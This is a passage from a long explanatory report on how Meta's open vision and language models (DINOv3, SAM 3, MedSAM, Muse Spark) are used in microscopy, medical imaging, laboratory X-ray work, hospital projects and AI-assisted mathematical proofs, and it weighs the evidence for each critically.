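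FINO's advantage is clearest when few labels are available. With 1% of the labels, or about 940 images, it scored 50.9 on cells, compared with 29.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning every weight on a few hundred images can make a model fit those images too closely. In the wildlife test, fine-tuning DINOv3 lowered its score from 51.4 to 43.4, even with all the labels.

The cell results don't settle the question of batch effects. FINO can suppress unwanted records, but the best version for cells suppressed none and only encouraged the antibody. Its features became less dependent on cell type, which is useful, but Gardès and colleagues did not repeat the drug test in which Cell-DINO lost 28% of its score.

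The researchers tested how well the features work on images from other collections. After training on the Human Protein Atlas, FINO grouped proteins in OpenCell, a separate collection, with a score of 58.8 out of 100. Frozen DINOv3 scored 46.6, and a version fine-tuned with labels scored 53.0. The benefit was much smaller for X-rays. FINO trained on one public collection reached an AUROC of 88.0 on another, compared with 87.0 for frozen DINOv3. The researchers trained a new classifier for the second collection, so a hospital with no labelled X-rays of its own might not do as well.

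*Generalization of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Protein Localization Across Microscopy Domains* (2026), a study by other researchers, gives some support for the result on cells. It tested the original DINO method on OpenCell. A model trained on other images did slightly better than one trained on OpenCell itself, which scored 0.631. The study concludes that even models trained on unrelated images can work well on a new microscopy dataset. That is more optimistic than FINO's results with frozen DINOv3, but the two used different tests. *MorphoHELM* (2026), a benchmark for microscopy models, includes an untrained network for comparison, because some of a model's score can come from its structure rather than from what it learned.

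Outsiders can run FINO's training code, but Gardès and colleagues write that laboratory policy prevents them from sharing the trained weights. A hospital that wants to use FINO must therefore repeat the training. Cell-DINO's weights are public.

### How SAM 3 turns a prompt into outlines

DINOv3's features describe an image, but many scientists need the exact boundary of a tumour or a cell. Drawing these boundaries is called segmentation. With earlier versions of Segment Anything, a user clicked on an object or drew a box around it, and the model outlined that one object. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that outlines every object of the same kind when the user types a short phrase, such as "striped cat", or draws a box around one example.

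SAM 3 first turns the image and the prompt into features and combines them. It then proposes a number of candidate objects, each with an outline and a score for how well it matches the prompt. A separate part of the network estimates the probability that the image contains anything of that kind at all. The final score is the product of the two:

final score = P(the concept is in the image) × P(this candidate matches, if it is)

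If the concept has a 0.9 probability of being in the image and a candidate scores 0.8, the candidate's final score is 0.72. If the concept's probability is only 0.05, the same candidate gets 0.04, and SAM 3 would normally discard it. This reduces false outlines in images that don't contain the object. In video, SAM 3 also follows each object from frame to frame.

Software produced many of the labels used to train SAM 3. An AI model suggested phrases for each image, and the version of SAM 3 at the time drew the outlines. People then checked whether the outlines were accurate and whether any objects were missing. Later, versions of Llama trained on their decisions took over much of the checking, and people concentrated on the failures. This roughly doubled the speed of the work. The main training set has 52 million outlines for 4 million different phrases.

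On LVIS, a standard test with everyday objects, SAM 3 scored 48.8, compared with 38.5 for the previous best model. It can process an image with more than 100 objects in 30 milliseconds on one Nvidia H200 processor. Results on everyday objects are weak evidence of performance on scientific images, where a phrase such as "xylem vessel" may not help the model find the right grey shapes. Drawing a box around one vessel may work better, and Carion and colleagues recommend giving the model examples of rare objects. The user can also remove wrong results by marking them with a negative box.

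### The Dice score

Researchers usually compare a model's outline with an expert's by calculating the Dice score. If A is the set of pixels the expert marked and B the set the model marked:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| ÷ (|A| + |B|)

Suppose the true region has 900 pixels, the model marks 1,000, and 800 of them overlap:

Dice = (2 × 800) ÷ (900 + 1,000) = 1,600 ÷ 1,900 ≈ 0.84

A perfect match scores 1, and no overlap scores 0. The formula is F1 applied to pixels. Some studies instead divide the overlap by the total area covered by either outline, which gives a lower number for the same result. Here that would be 800 ÷ 1,100, or about 0.73.

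A model can get a good Dice score and still make a serious mistake. If the scan also contained a second tumour of 20 pixels and the model missed it completely, the score would be 1,600 ÷ 1,920, which is still about 0.83, even though the missed tumour could be the most important thing in the scan for the patient.

### MedSAM and medical scans

The original Segment Anything gave uneven results on medical images. *LuGSAM*, which presents a method for chest X-rays, cites a study in which the overlap score (the same measure as the 0.73 above) ranged from 0.11 on spine scans to 0.87 on hip X-rays. *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images*, a review, finds that the model works well on objects with clear edges and high contrast but poorly on small lesions and three-dimensional scans.

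Bo Wang's group in Toronto developed MedSAM to fix this. In *Segment anything in medical images*, Ma, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Segment Anything on 1.57 million medical images with outlines. The user draws a box around the organ or tumour, and MedSAM outlines what is inside. Ma and colleagues compared it with the original model and with U-Net and DeepLabV3+, two established types of network that they trained separately for each kind of scan.

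MedSAM came first on most of the 86 tasks that resembled its training data, and the original Segment Anything came last on almost all of them. Another 60 tasks used new datasets or new kinds of object. On one of these, segmenting cancer of the upper throat, MedSAM had a median Dice score of 0.88, well above the others. The specialist networks, U-Net and DeepLabV3+, lost much of their advantage on unfamiliar images. On one set of kidney scans, they scored 0.85 and 0.86, while the original Segment Anything scored 0.90.

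The group also measured how much time MedSAM saves. Two experts outlined adrenal tumours by hand, then by correcting MedSAM's outlines. Correcting took each of them about 82–83% less time. This is probably the most useful result for a hospital, because an expert still approves every outline. MedSAM has trouble with branching blood vessels, since a box around an artery in the eye usually contains veins too.

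A scan of the body is a stack of images, and MedSAM processes each one separately. In *MedSAM2*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the newer Segment Anything Model 2, which handles video, to process the stack as a whole. They fine-tuned it on more than 455,000 three-dimensional images and 76,000 video frames. *MedSAM2* reports a user study covering 5,000 lesions in CT scans and 3,984 in MRI scans of the liver. The group's entry in Microsoft's model catalogue (Wanglab, *MedSAM2*) says the model reduces the cost of manual outlining by over 85%.

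### MedSAM against a specialised model

An independent study from Oslo gives a less favourable picture of MedSAM. Skrede, Pradhan and colleagues (*Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, 2026) trained their own model to find tumours in microscope images of tissue, using more than 20,000 images from 4,305 patients with four types of cancer. They then tested it on other groups of patients, including people with breast cancer, which was not in the training data.

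For comparison, they gave MedSAM a box around the area a pathologist had marked as tumour. They also scored the box alone, as if everything inside it were tumour. Finally, they gave MedSAM a box around all the tissue, so it had to find the tumour without help. The table shows average Dice scores for five of the eight patient groups.

| Type of cancer | Oslo model | MedSAM, box around tumour | Box alone | MedSAM, box around tissue |
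|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Endometrial (Innsbruck) | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Lung | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Prostate | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Breast (2000–2004) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

MedSAM scored 0.79 for colorectal cancer, but the pathologist's box alone scored 0.74. Across all eight groups, MedSAM improved on the box's score by between 0.01 and 0.11. It was not usable for this task without the pathologist's help.

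Skrede and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not ideal, because MedSAM is an interactive tool and was not designed mainly for tumours in tissue images. The result still matters for any study that reports high scores for a model prompted with a box, because readers need to know how much of the score came from the person who drew the box.

The Oslo researchers also scanned the same colorectal samples on five scanners, three of which they had not used in training, and their model's average score stayed between 0.83 and 0.85. Moving to new patients and hospitals had a larger effect, with the colorectal cancer score falling from about 0.90–0.91 on the patients used for training to 0.85 on the new ones. These results come from a specialised model with a large and varied training set, so they don't show that MedSAM or DINOv3 would perform as consistently.

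The specialised model found no tumour in 33% of the images from one group of bladder cancer patients, although every image contained tumour. These samples were small fragments from early-stage cancers. Given a box around the tumour, MedSAM scored 0.75 on the same group, but the box alone scored 0.74.

Experts also disagree about where a tumour ends. When two pathologists outlined the same 304 breast cancer images, their average Dice score was 0.77. One of them had also outlined the images about two years earlier, and that pathologist's two sets of outlines had a Dice score of 0.91. The Oslo model scored 0.88 against the same pathologist, probably in part because that person had marked all the training images. A higher score may therefore mean that a model more closely reproduces one expert's habits.

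### X-ray images at Berkeley Lab

SYNAPS-I, a project led by Berkeley Lab with 60 researchers across five national laboratories, uses DINOv3 and SAM 3 together. It is part of the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in late 2025 to speed up science with AI and the Department of Energy runs. Meta says its role is to provide the two models, which the laboratories fine-tuned on their own images. Because the weights are open, the laboratories can keep unpublished data on government computers.

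The laboratories need the help because their equipment has become so fast. Some detectors that used to record one image every six seconds now record 100,000 a second. Experts can't outline structures in that many images by hand, and they may want results while an experiment is still running so they can adjust it.

The team's demonstration was about drought in grapevines. At Berkeley Lab's Advanced Light Source, researchers took 3D X-ray scans of vine stems as the plants dried out. SAM 3 outlined the structures in each scan, and DINOv3 helped identify them. The resulting 3D map showed which of the tiny water-carrying vessels were full and which were dry. Plant scientists could use such maps to study how some vines survive drought.

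Meta says each scan used to take a month of expert work and now takes about 15 minutes. The new method runs on 300 Nvidia A100 processors, so each scan uses 75 processor-hours if all of them run for the full 15 minutes. The comparison excludes the work of preparing labelled images for fine-tuning. A laboratory with access to a supercomputer still saves a great deal of time.

The evidence for accuracy is much weaker. Meta gives no Dice score, no comparison with another method and no count of how many vessels the system labelled correctly. SYNAPS-I also covers neutron data, but the only result Meta describes is from X-rays. If the system outlined a vessel perfectly but labelled it dry when it was full, researchers could draw the wrong conclusion about drought. To check for such errors, the team could ask experts to label a few stems not used for fine-tuning, then calculate separate scores for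 full and dry vessels.

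## Early projects in hospitals and medical schools

Meta has publicised medical projects on epilepsy, infant breathing tubes, heart failure, dementia and wheelchair safety. It explains what each tool is supposed to do but gives no measurements from patients. An older project at the Mayo Clinic, RadOnc-GPT, does have published test results, though the later ones come from a version that runs on an OpenAI model.

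### From a prototype to patient care

Suppose a university builds a model that predicts heart failure from old scans. Before doctors can rely on it, the developers would normally go through four stages:

1. **Testing on past cases.** They run the model on old records with the outcome hidden, then compare its predictions with what happened. Some records should come from hospitals that supplied no training data.
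2. **A prospective study.** They run it on new patients, often without showing doctors the results at first. Problems with missing records or a new scanner tend to appear at this stage.
3. **A randomised trial.** Chance decides which patients are treated with the tool's help. An accurate tool can still make no difference if doctors ignore it or have no useful treatment to offer.
4. **Regulatory clearance.** In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may market software for diagnosis or treatment. In the European Union, the software needs a CE mark.

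Developers don't always follow this order. The FDA has cleared many AI imaging tools based on past cases alone, so clearance doesn't mean a trial has found a benefit to patients.

A Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women sets a much higher standard, though it tested a commercial mammography system, not one of Meta's models. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the other group, the software scored each examination for risk, and usually only the highest-risk ones went to two radiologists.

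Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not increase false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The trial mainly measured the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. The rate was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, there were roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure, but it did not show that it was better, because a difference of 11 women could easily be chance. It also did not measure whether fewer women died.

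### Simulating seizures in Paris

About 65 million people have epilepsy, and drugs don't control seizures in roughly a third of them, according to the review *Deep learning in intracranial EEG for seizure detection* (2025). Surgery can cure some of these patients if the surgeon removes the whole *epileptogenic zone*, the smallest area of the brain's surface whose removal stops the seizures. Removing too much can damage speech, movement or memory. To find the zone, doctors often place electrodes inside the skull, wait for seizures and study the recordings by eye.

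Pierre Bourdillon, a neurosurgeon at the Rothschild Foundation Hospital, wants to simulate seizures that begin in different parts of the brain. A doctor would look for the simulation that best matches a patient's seizures, and the place where the simulated seizure begins would suggest where to operate or place an implant. Meta justifies the approach by saying that epilepsy "can't be directly visualized in brain images". That is true for many patients, but in others an MRI scan shows the scar or malformation that causes the seizures.

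Meta lists TRIBE v2, Brain2Qwerty v2, DINOv3 and its NeuralSet software among the project's tools without explaining what each one does. The two brain models were trained on recordings from volunteers, which contained no examples of how a seizure spreads. Meta also mentions possible research on restoring speech and movement after brain injuries, which seems a more natural use for Brain2Qwerty.

Other researchers already simulate seizures without Meta's models. *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort* (2025) uses an established method that works roughly as follows:

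1. MRI scans show the regions of a patient's brain and how strongly they are connected.
2. Each region gets a set of equations, called the Epileptor, that can switch between normal activity and a seizure.
3. The researchers make the suspected regions more excitable and run the simulation.
4. They calculate what electrodes in the brain would record and compare it with the patient's real recordings.

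One of the equations shows how a seizure starts, spreads and stops. In a simplified form, for region i:

dzᵢ/dt = (1/τ) × [4(xᵢ − eᵢ) − zᵢ − Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is the electrical activity of region i, eᵢ is its excitability, and zᵢ is a slowly changing quantity that holds seizures back. Kᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from region j to region i, and τ sets how slowly zᵢ changes. If eᵢ is high, zᵢ falls until a seizure starts. The seizure raises xᵢ, which makes zᵢ rise until the seizure ends. A seizure in region j makes xⱼ larger than xᵢ, which lowers zᵢ and can spread the seizure to region i.

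*Virtual epilepsy patient cohort* simulates seizures from two hypotheses about the zone, one from the computer method and one from doctors. It also simulates electrical stimulation through the electrodes. In one example, a current of 1.5 milliamperes caused a seizure, but 1 milliampere did not.

Matching a simulation to a patient may be difficult. One patient in the cohort had two types of seizure, one confined to the left temporal lobe and one that spread to the other side of the brain. Seizures that start in different places can also look alike by the time they reach an electrode, so several simulations may fit equally well.

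Meta doesn't report how many patients Bourdillon has simulated or how often the best match pointed to the right region. Researchers could first test the predictions on past surgical patients. If a patient's seizures stopped after surgery, the predicted region should lie inside the tissue the surgeon removed. This test is fairly easy to pass when the surgeon removed a large area, so the researchers should also include failed operations. In those cases, the predicted region should often lie at least partly outside the removed tissue.

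A randomised trial is needed to find out whether simulations improve surgery. French hospitals set up such a trial, EPINOV, for the older method. It compares surgery planned with and without a virtual model of the patient's brain.

### A virtual-reality coach in Louisiana

Some procedures that medical students have to learn are risky for patients when a beginner performs them, and many hospitals have few experts to teach students. Peter DeBlieux's team at Louisiana State University (LSU) is developing COPES, a coaching system for Meta's Quest 3 headset. According to Meta, it will assess a trainee's technique, communication with the patient, clinical reasoning and decisions, and give feedback during the procedure.

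COPES uses Muse Glimmer, SAM 3 and DINOv3, among other models. Meta doesn't say what each one does, but Glimmer could write the feedback while the other two track hands and instruments. The image models would be more useful if COPES also tracked real hands or a training mannequin through the headset's cameras, because in a fully virtual scene the software already has the needle's position.

Some evidence supports virtual-reality training in general. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP, 2026) cites several studies in which virtual team training improved communication and leadership about as much as conventional high-fidelity simulation. It notes that the software can record a trainee's performance automatically, which helps instructors review it afterwards. Existing modules cover skills such as managing a patient's airway and using ultrasound to guide a needle into a blood vessel.

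*Middle Line Procedure Surgical Training in VR* (Jamerson, 2024) describes an earlier project of this kind with LSU's emergency medicine department. It simulated an injection into the neck that requires both hands and ultrasound guidance, and the developers hoped it would become a national training standard. It is unclear whether COPES builds on that work.

Evidence from earlier VR systems doesn't show that an AI coach gives good advice. Software can measure a needle's angle or count failed attempts quite objectively. Judging whether a student explained a risk clearly is harder, and a language model may give fluent but wrong feedback. Beginners are especially vulnerable because they don't yet know enough to spot the mistake.

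Meta's release appears to be the only public description of COPES, and it gives neither the number of trainees nor a comparison with human instructors. The team could begin by checking whether the system's scores agree with those of experienced teachers. It could then give every student the same headset and exercises but switch on the coach for only half of them, chosen at random. Examiners who didn't know which students had used the coach would test them all on a mannequin. Comparing COPES with no training would be less useful, because any benefit might come from the extra practice.

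### The five-university grants

On 29 October 2026 Meta announced $2 million in grants to five universities, an average of $400,000 each. Its release doesn't give the actual split and describes projects at only three of the five.

| University | Researchers named | Aim of the project described |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana State | Michael Dunham | Detect displaced breathing tubes and signs of distress in infants |
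| Ohio State | Yuan Xue, Yuchi Han, Xia Ning | Predict the risk of a common form of heart failure |
| Indiana | David Crandall | Help AI systems and social robots talk with people who have dementia |
| Caltech | None | None given |
| UTHealth Houston | None | None given |

LSU's announcement, summarised by Targeted News Service, mentions five projects on four campuses. One is the infant project. The other four are meant to tell patients what to expect after surgery, alert staff to falls, improve cancer care and train doctors in virtual reality. The virtual reality project is probably COPES.

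Dunham's Eyes-On project concerns infants who breathe through a tracheostomy, a tube that enters the windpipe through an opening in the neck. They can't cry out if the tube comes loose, and staff can't watch them every minute. *From PICU to home* (2026), a paper on airway safety, explains why replacing the tube can be difficult. An infant's neck is short and its tissues move easily, and soon after surgery the opening has not healed into a stable channel. Someone replacing the tube can push it into the wrong place.

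Eyes-On analyses video from a bedside camera, and the team is exploring Meta's SAM models for tracking the tube. The project began before the October grant. LSU Health New Orleans' *Dr. Michael Dunham Awarded NSF Collaborative Grant for AI-Driven Medical Privacy Research* (2025) describes the detector as patented. It also reports a $1.2 million National Science Foundation grant shared by researchers at LSU, its medical centre and Kansas State University. They are developing ways to share and learn from patient videos without exposing patients' identities. Sharing matters because hospitals have few recordings of this kind of emergency.

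Meta says that a proof of concept has been published but gives no results from it. The most important figures would be the number of displaced tubes the system misses and the number of false alarms. Suppose it checks each infant once a minute and is wrong only once in 1,000 checks:

1,440 checks a day × 0.001 ≈ 1.4 false alarms per infant per day

A ward with 20 such infants would have about 29 false alarms a day, and nurses might start to ignore the alarms. *From PICU to home* warns that thick secretions can block the narrow tubes used for infants. A camera can't see inside the tube, so Eyes-On would have to recognise a blockage from the infant's distress.

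The Ohio State project deals with heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, in which the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood but is usually too stiff to fill properly. This condition accounts for about half of all heart failure cases. Doctors often miss it early because the symptoms resemble those of obesity and other common conditions. The researchers want to predict who will develop it from patients' medical records, abdominal CT scans taken for other reasons, and, where available, recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs).

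Many patients will have no ECG on file, so the team is designing the model to handle missing data. But a doctor may have ordered an ECG because of a suspected heart problem, and the model could learn to treat the existence of the test as a warning sign. It would then score well on past cases, but its predictions would mostly reflect what the doctor already suspected. The researchers could check for this by reporting accuracy separately for patients who had never had a heart test, since they would gain most from an early warning.

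At Indiana, Crandall is studying conversations with older people who have dementia. Standard conversational AI often handles their communication difficulties poorly and leaves them frustrated. Crandall's group wants software that analyses these conversations and adapts to each person. The group will need to measure how often the system misunderstands someone. It will also need to handle consent carefully, because some participants may not fully understand that they are being recorded.

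Indiana University's *A leader in human-centered AI research*, a paid article, describes an earlier social robot, I.R.I.S., which the university built with the Toyota Research Institute. The robot offers suggestions to help people find purpose in their lives. The article also describes a moving encounter between the robot and a young man with special needs at a United Nations summit. A single encounter reported in a university's advertising is weak evidence that a robot would help people with dementia over months of use.

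### Assistive robotics in Pittsburgh

The University of Pittsburgh's robotics project has far more funding than any of the grant projects. The US government health research agency ARPA-H is providing up to $41.5 million for RAMMP, a platform that combines a powered wheelchair with robotic assistance. Meta's *Reimagining Independence* (2026) says that about 5.5 million people in the United States use wheelchairs and that emergency departments treat more than 100,000 wheelchair-related injuries a year, often from trips and falls.

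RAMMP needs to recognise kerbs, cups and the buttons that open automatic doors. Its developers use Meta's models mainly to build a smaller one:

1. SAM outlines objects in training images, so people don't have to draw every label.
2. The team fine-tunes a fast object detector called RF-DETR on these images, using features from DINOv2.
3. The detector processes the camera images on the wheelchair itself.

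Running the detector on the wheelchair avoids delays from a poor network connection. At 6 kilometres an hour, a wheelchair travels about 80 centimetres in half a second, far enough to go over a kerb. The small computer also has to save battery power and avoid overheating, so the engineers sometimes accept less precise outlines to make the detector faster. If SAM's automatic labels regularly miss kerbs in shadow, the detector may learn to miss them too, and a test that used SAM's labels as the correct answers would not reveal the problem.

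Meta's post discusses running DINOv3 and SAM on portable devices, but the first prototype, which the post describes in detail, uses DINOv2 and needs SAM only to prepare the training data. The team plans to add DINOv3 and SAM 3.1 later.

The developers say object recognition is ready for real-world testing, and they are working on voice and touch controls. Wheelchair users and clinicians help design the robot. The developers also test ideas in a *digital twin*, a computer simulation of the robot and its surroundings, so they can try dangerous situations without hurting anyone.

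Meta gives no detection rate, number of users or safety results. Sivashankar Sivakanthan, the project's chief of staff, says that performance "is not measured by benchmark accuracy alone", but the post doesn't report benchmark accuracy either. The most important results for users would be how often the system misses a kerb, how many everyday tasks they can finish without help, and whether they have fewer accidents than with their usual wheelchair.

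### RadOnc-GPT and AIChat

*RadOnc-GPT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on patient records from the Mayo Clinic's Arizona hospital for three text tasks: writing a radiation regimen, choosing the type of radiation, and supplying diagnostic descriptions and codes. Chan, writing about Meta's 2025 summit in Austin, says the model "automates treatment planning" for cancer patients at Mayo, which is much more than the paper claims. The model did not calculate where to aim the beams, which is a large part of treatment planning.

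The fine-tuned model scored higher than general language models on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases the output shares with a reference text. ROUGE is a poor measure of safety. The phrases "60 Gy in 30 fractions" and "70 Gy in 30 fractions" share four of their five words, but the second dose is a sixth higher. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that ROUGE might not reflect clinical accuracy and that the model's clinical value still needed confirmation.

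The Mayo group later used the same name for a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4, which hospitals cannot download. In *Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages*, Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2024) connected the system to patient records and had it draft replies to 158 past patient messages. Clinicians and nurses rated its replies slightly higher than the care team's for clarity and empathy, and about the same for completeness and correctness. The researchers estimated that the system would save nurses 5.2 minutes per message and clinicians 2.4.

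These results are useful, but they belong to the first of the four stages because the system did not answer new patients. They also weaken RadOnc-GPT as an example of what open models make possible, because by the time of the Austin summit the group had already published work with a closed model under the same name.

AIChat, UTHealth Houston's chat platform, is a more straightforward use of Llama. Chan says it securely handles protected health information, the legal term for identifiable patient records. A general chat service doesn't normally need FDA clearance, but AIChat could need it if the university offered it for diagnosing patients. Neither Chan nor Lauter reports how many people use AIChat, how much time it saves or how often its answers are wrong. UTHealth is among the 2026 grant recipients, so its partnership with Meta has continued, but Meta's announcement doesn't mention AIChat.

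## Proofs written with AI in mathematics

On 2 October 2026, Meta published six papers that mathematicians had written with Muse Spark, its family of general-purpose models. According to Meta's *Solving Open Research Problems Together* (2026), five of the papers answer previously open questions.

### How the mathematicians worked

The mathematicians used Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2 in Thinking Mode through the ordinary chat interface at meta.ai. They had no custom software for running many attempts at once. Meta gives four rules for the collaboration:

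- A team of mathematicians guided the research and used Muse Spark to explore ideas and develop arguments.
- A second group of mathematicians reviewed the work.
- Each paper marks which passages the researchers mainly drafted and which the AI drafted.
- Each paper credits the earlier research it builds on.

The third rule is unusually open, but it records who wrote a passage, not who had the idea. A mathematician may have planned a calculation that the model wrote out, or written up an argument that the model suggested.

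The second rule is weaker than a journal's review by outside referees. Meta describes the four reviewers of one paper as mathematicians "on our team", and they refined the arguments as well as checking them. People who have helped repair a proof can find it harder to notice its remaining errors.

Mathematicians elsewhere have described a similar division of labour in more detail. *The stability conjecture for the Bernoulli problem in dimension four* (2026) reports that its authors spent more than a year on a 30-page draft without AI, then finished the proof in three to four months with it. They designed every statement and proof strategy. The models handled routine revisions, carried changes through the dependent parts of the proof and identified new obstacles, but contributed no new mathematical insight. The authors estimate that the work went three times faster with AI, but this is hard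 to test because the last months might have gone faster anyway once the strategy was in place.

### Fitting an ellipsoid through random points

Aykut Arslan wrote a paper with Muse Spark on how many random points can lie on the surface of one ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse. The ellipsoid can stretch and turn, but its centre stays at the origin. Each point has d coordinates, all drawn independently from the standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

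The answer is about d²/4 points, or 2,500 when d is 100. As d grows, the probability of an exact fit approaches 1 if the number of points stays a fixed percentage below d²/4, and 0 if it stays a fixed percentage above. Arslan's result leaves open what happens exactly at the threshold.

Two dimensions are enough to show the difficulty. A centred ellipse has the equation:

ax² + 2bxy + cy² = 1

There are three unknowns, so three points usually determine them. Take the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The first gives a = 1, the second gives c = 1, and the third then gives b = 2.125. The curve is:

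x² + 4.25xy + y² = 1

This is a hyperbola, which has two separate branches. No ellipse centred at the origin can pass through these three points, because the third lies inside the triangle formed by the origin and the other two, and an ellipse always bulges outwards between two of its points.

In d dimensions, a d × d table of numbers S replaces a, b and c, and every point x on the surface must satisfy:

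xᵀSx = d

The table is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 free numbers, or 5,050 when d is 100. Each point adds one linear equation. With more than 5,050 random points, the equations have no common solution, so no fit exists. With fewer points, solutions exist, but they may describe a surface that extends to infinity like the hyperbola.

To describe an ellipsoid, S must have no negative *eigenvalues*. The eigenvalues are d numbers that set the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes, and an eigenvalue λ gives a half-axis of length √(d/λ). In the two-dimensional example they are 3.125 and −1.125, and the negative one makes the curve a hyperbola. An eigenvalue of zero gives an infinitely long axis, which turns the ellipsoid into a cylinder, and the theorems allow this case.

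Misiakiewicz and Wen (2026), in *The sharp SAT/UNSAT phase transition in random ellipsoid fitting*, explain why this condition halves the number of points. In outline:

1. Treat each symmetric table as a single point in a space of D = d(d + 1)/2 dimensions. The tables without negative eigenvalues form a cone in this space, because multiplying one by a positive number gives another.
2. Leave the overall size of S free for the moment. The tables that satisfy the equations for n points then form a flat slice through the tip of the cone, with D − n + 1 dimensions. More points make the slice smaller. An ellipsoid exists if the slice meets the cone somewhere other than the tip.
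3. If the slice points in a completely random direction, the outcome depends on a measure of the cone's size called its *statistical dimension*, δ. The slice almost always meets the cone when n is well below δ, and almost always misses it when n is well above.
4. To find δ, draw a random symmetric table Z and split it into a part with positive eigenvalues, Z₊, and a part with negative ones, so that Z = Z₊ − Z₋. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to that of Z, which is D on average. Since Z and −Z are equally likely, each part accounts for half.

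The statistical dimension is the average squared length of the positive part:

δ = D/2 = d(d + 1)/4

For d = 100 this gives 2,525. The difference from 2,500 becomes negligible as d grows.

The argument is not yet a proof, because the slice's direction isn't completely random. Each equation comes from a point with only 100 coordinates, which determine all 5,050 numbers in the equation. Bandeira and Maillard dealt with much of this problem in 2025, when they proved the threshold for approximate fits. Their result allowed a small average error below the threshold, and above it ruled out only ellipsoids that were not extremely narrow in any direction. Misiakiewicz and Wen removed both limitations.

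Before 2026, mathematicians had proved only that an exact fit exists for up to some small fraction of d² points. *Sharp Phase Transition for Ellipsoid Fitting* (De la Cerda, Potechin and colleagues, 2026) suggests 1/1,000 as a safe estimate of that fraction in one of the earlier proofs. The true threshold is 250 times higher. The only upper limit mathematicians knew came from counting free numbers.

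The result is useful in statistics, where researchers often want to separate patterns shared by many measurements from the noise in each one. Misiakiewicz and Wen show that a standard method for this succeeds with high probability when the patterns have random directions and the number of independent patterns is below about N − 2√N, where N is the number of measurements. With 10,000 measurements, the limit is about 9,800 patterns.

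### Three other teams with the same threshold

Three teams outside Meta posted proofs in August 2026, at least five weeks before Meta published Arslan's paper. Misiakiewicz and Wen's proof, dated 12 August, also shows that, below the threshold, one can choose an ellipsoid whose axes do not differ greatly in length.

De la Cerda and colleagues followed two days later with a result that holds up to a margin, which vanishes extremely slowly as d grows. They built the ellipsoid explicitly by starting from a sphere and repeatedly correcting it. They needed a new construction because earlier ones probably fail at around d²/10 points. They used AI to polish the writing, and after they had finished, an AI tool found a connection to an earlier paper. The team says all the conceptual contributions are its own.

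Koehler and Sohn (2026) gave the broadest result on 28 August, in *Universality and sharp thresholds for ellipsoid fitting*. Their theorem covers many distributions besides the Gaussian and shows that the threshold depends only on the average fourth power of a coordinate. The extreme case in which every coordinate is 1 or −1 shows why the distribution matters. All the points are then the same distance from the origin, so one sphere passes through any number of them.

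Meta says that Arslan's team worked independently, used a different approach and learned of the other proofs after finishing. Four groups agree on the threshold, so it is very unlikely to be wrong, although their agreement can't guarantee that every step of Arslan's proof is correct. The August papers also show that mathematicians could solve the problem without relying on AI for their main ideas, so Arslan's result doesn't show that Muse Spark was necessary, though it may have saved Arslan a great deal of time.

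### A theorem on wave collapse

Leonard Dinh's paper with Muse Spark concerns an equation inspired by laser physics. One effect spreads the wave out and another squeezes it inwards. If the squeezing wins, the wave can become infinitely narrow and tall, which mathematicians call *blow-up*. In d dimensions, the wave u changes over time according to:

i ∂u/∂t = Δ²u − |u|^(8/d) u

The term with Δ², which depends on how sharply the wave curves, spreads it out. The last term focuses it. The wave's energy stays constant and consists of a spreading part minus a focusing part:

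E = ½ ∫|Δu|² − (1/p) ∫|u|^p, where p = 2 + 8/d

If the wave shrinks to half its width but keeps the same total mass, ∫|u|², both parts of the energy become 16 times larger. Narrowing the wave therefore favors neither focusing nor spreading, which makes this balanced, or *mass-critical*, case delicate. With a higher power in the focusing term, narrowing the wave strengthens focusing more than spreading.

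In *Blowup for Biharmonic NLS*, Boulenger and Lenzmann (2015) proved that waves in the second situation collapse in finite time if they are symmetric around a centre. In the balanced case they proved only that blow-up happens in finite or infinite time, so a wave might keep growing forever without collapsing. Dinh rules out that possibility for symmetric waves with negative energy in two or more dimensions.

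Computer simulations had suggested this answer in 2002, but they could not prove it, because a wave that is still growing when a simulation ends might collapse soon afterwards or never. The theorem proves the answer for every wave that meets its conditions.

Meta credits Dinh with choosing the problem and the key ideas of the proof. Muse Spark worked through calculations, tested possible arguments and helped revise the text, which two other mathematicians reviewed and refined. The model seems to have had a larger part in the ellipsoid paper, where it helped develop the proof strategies under Arslan's guidance.

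*Nonradial Finite-Time Blow-up for the Mass-Critical Inhomogeneous Biharmonic NLS* (2026), from the same month as Meta's announcement, proves a similar result without requiring symmetry. The result is for a related equation whose focusing strength varies from place to place, so it doesn't replace Dinh's theorem.

### Counterexamples in algebra

Joseph Phillip Brennan and Milana Golich worked with Muse Spark to disprove a conjecture about finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. For example, the four rotations and four reflections of a square form a group. In 2024 M. Kida conjectured that every *semiabelian* finite group is also *monomial*.

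A semiabelian group is one that mathematicians can build in steps from commutative groups, which are groups where the order of two operations doesn't matter. The symmetry group of a square is semiabelian because its rotations commute with each other, and combining them with one reflection produces the remaining symmetries.

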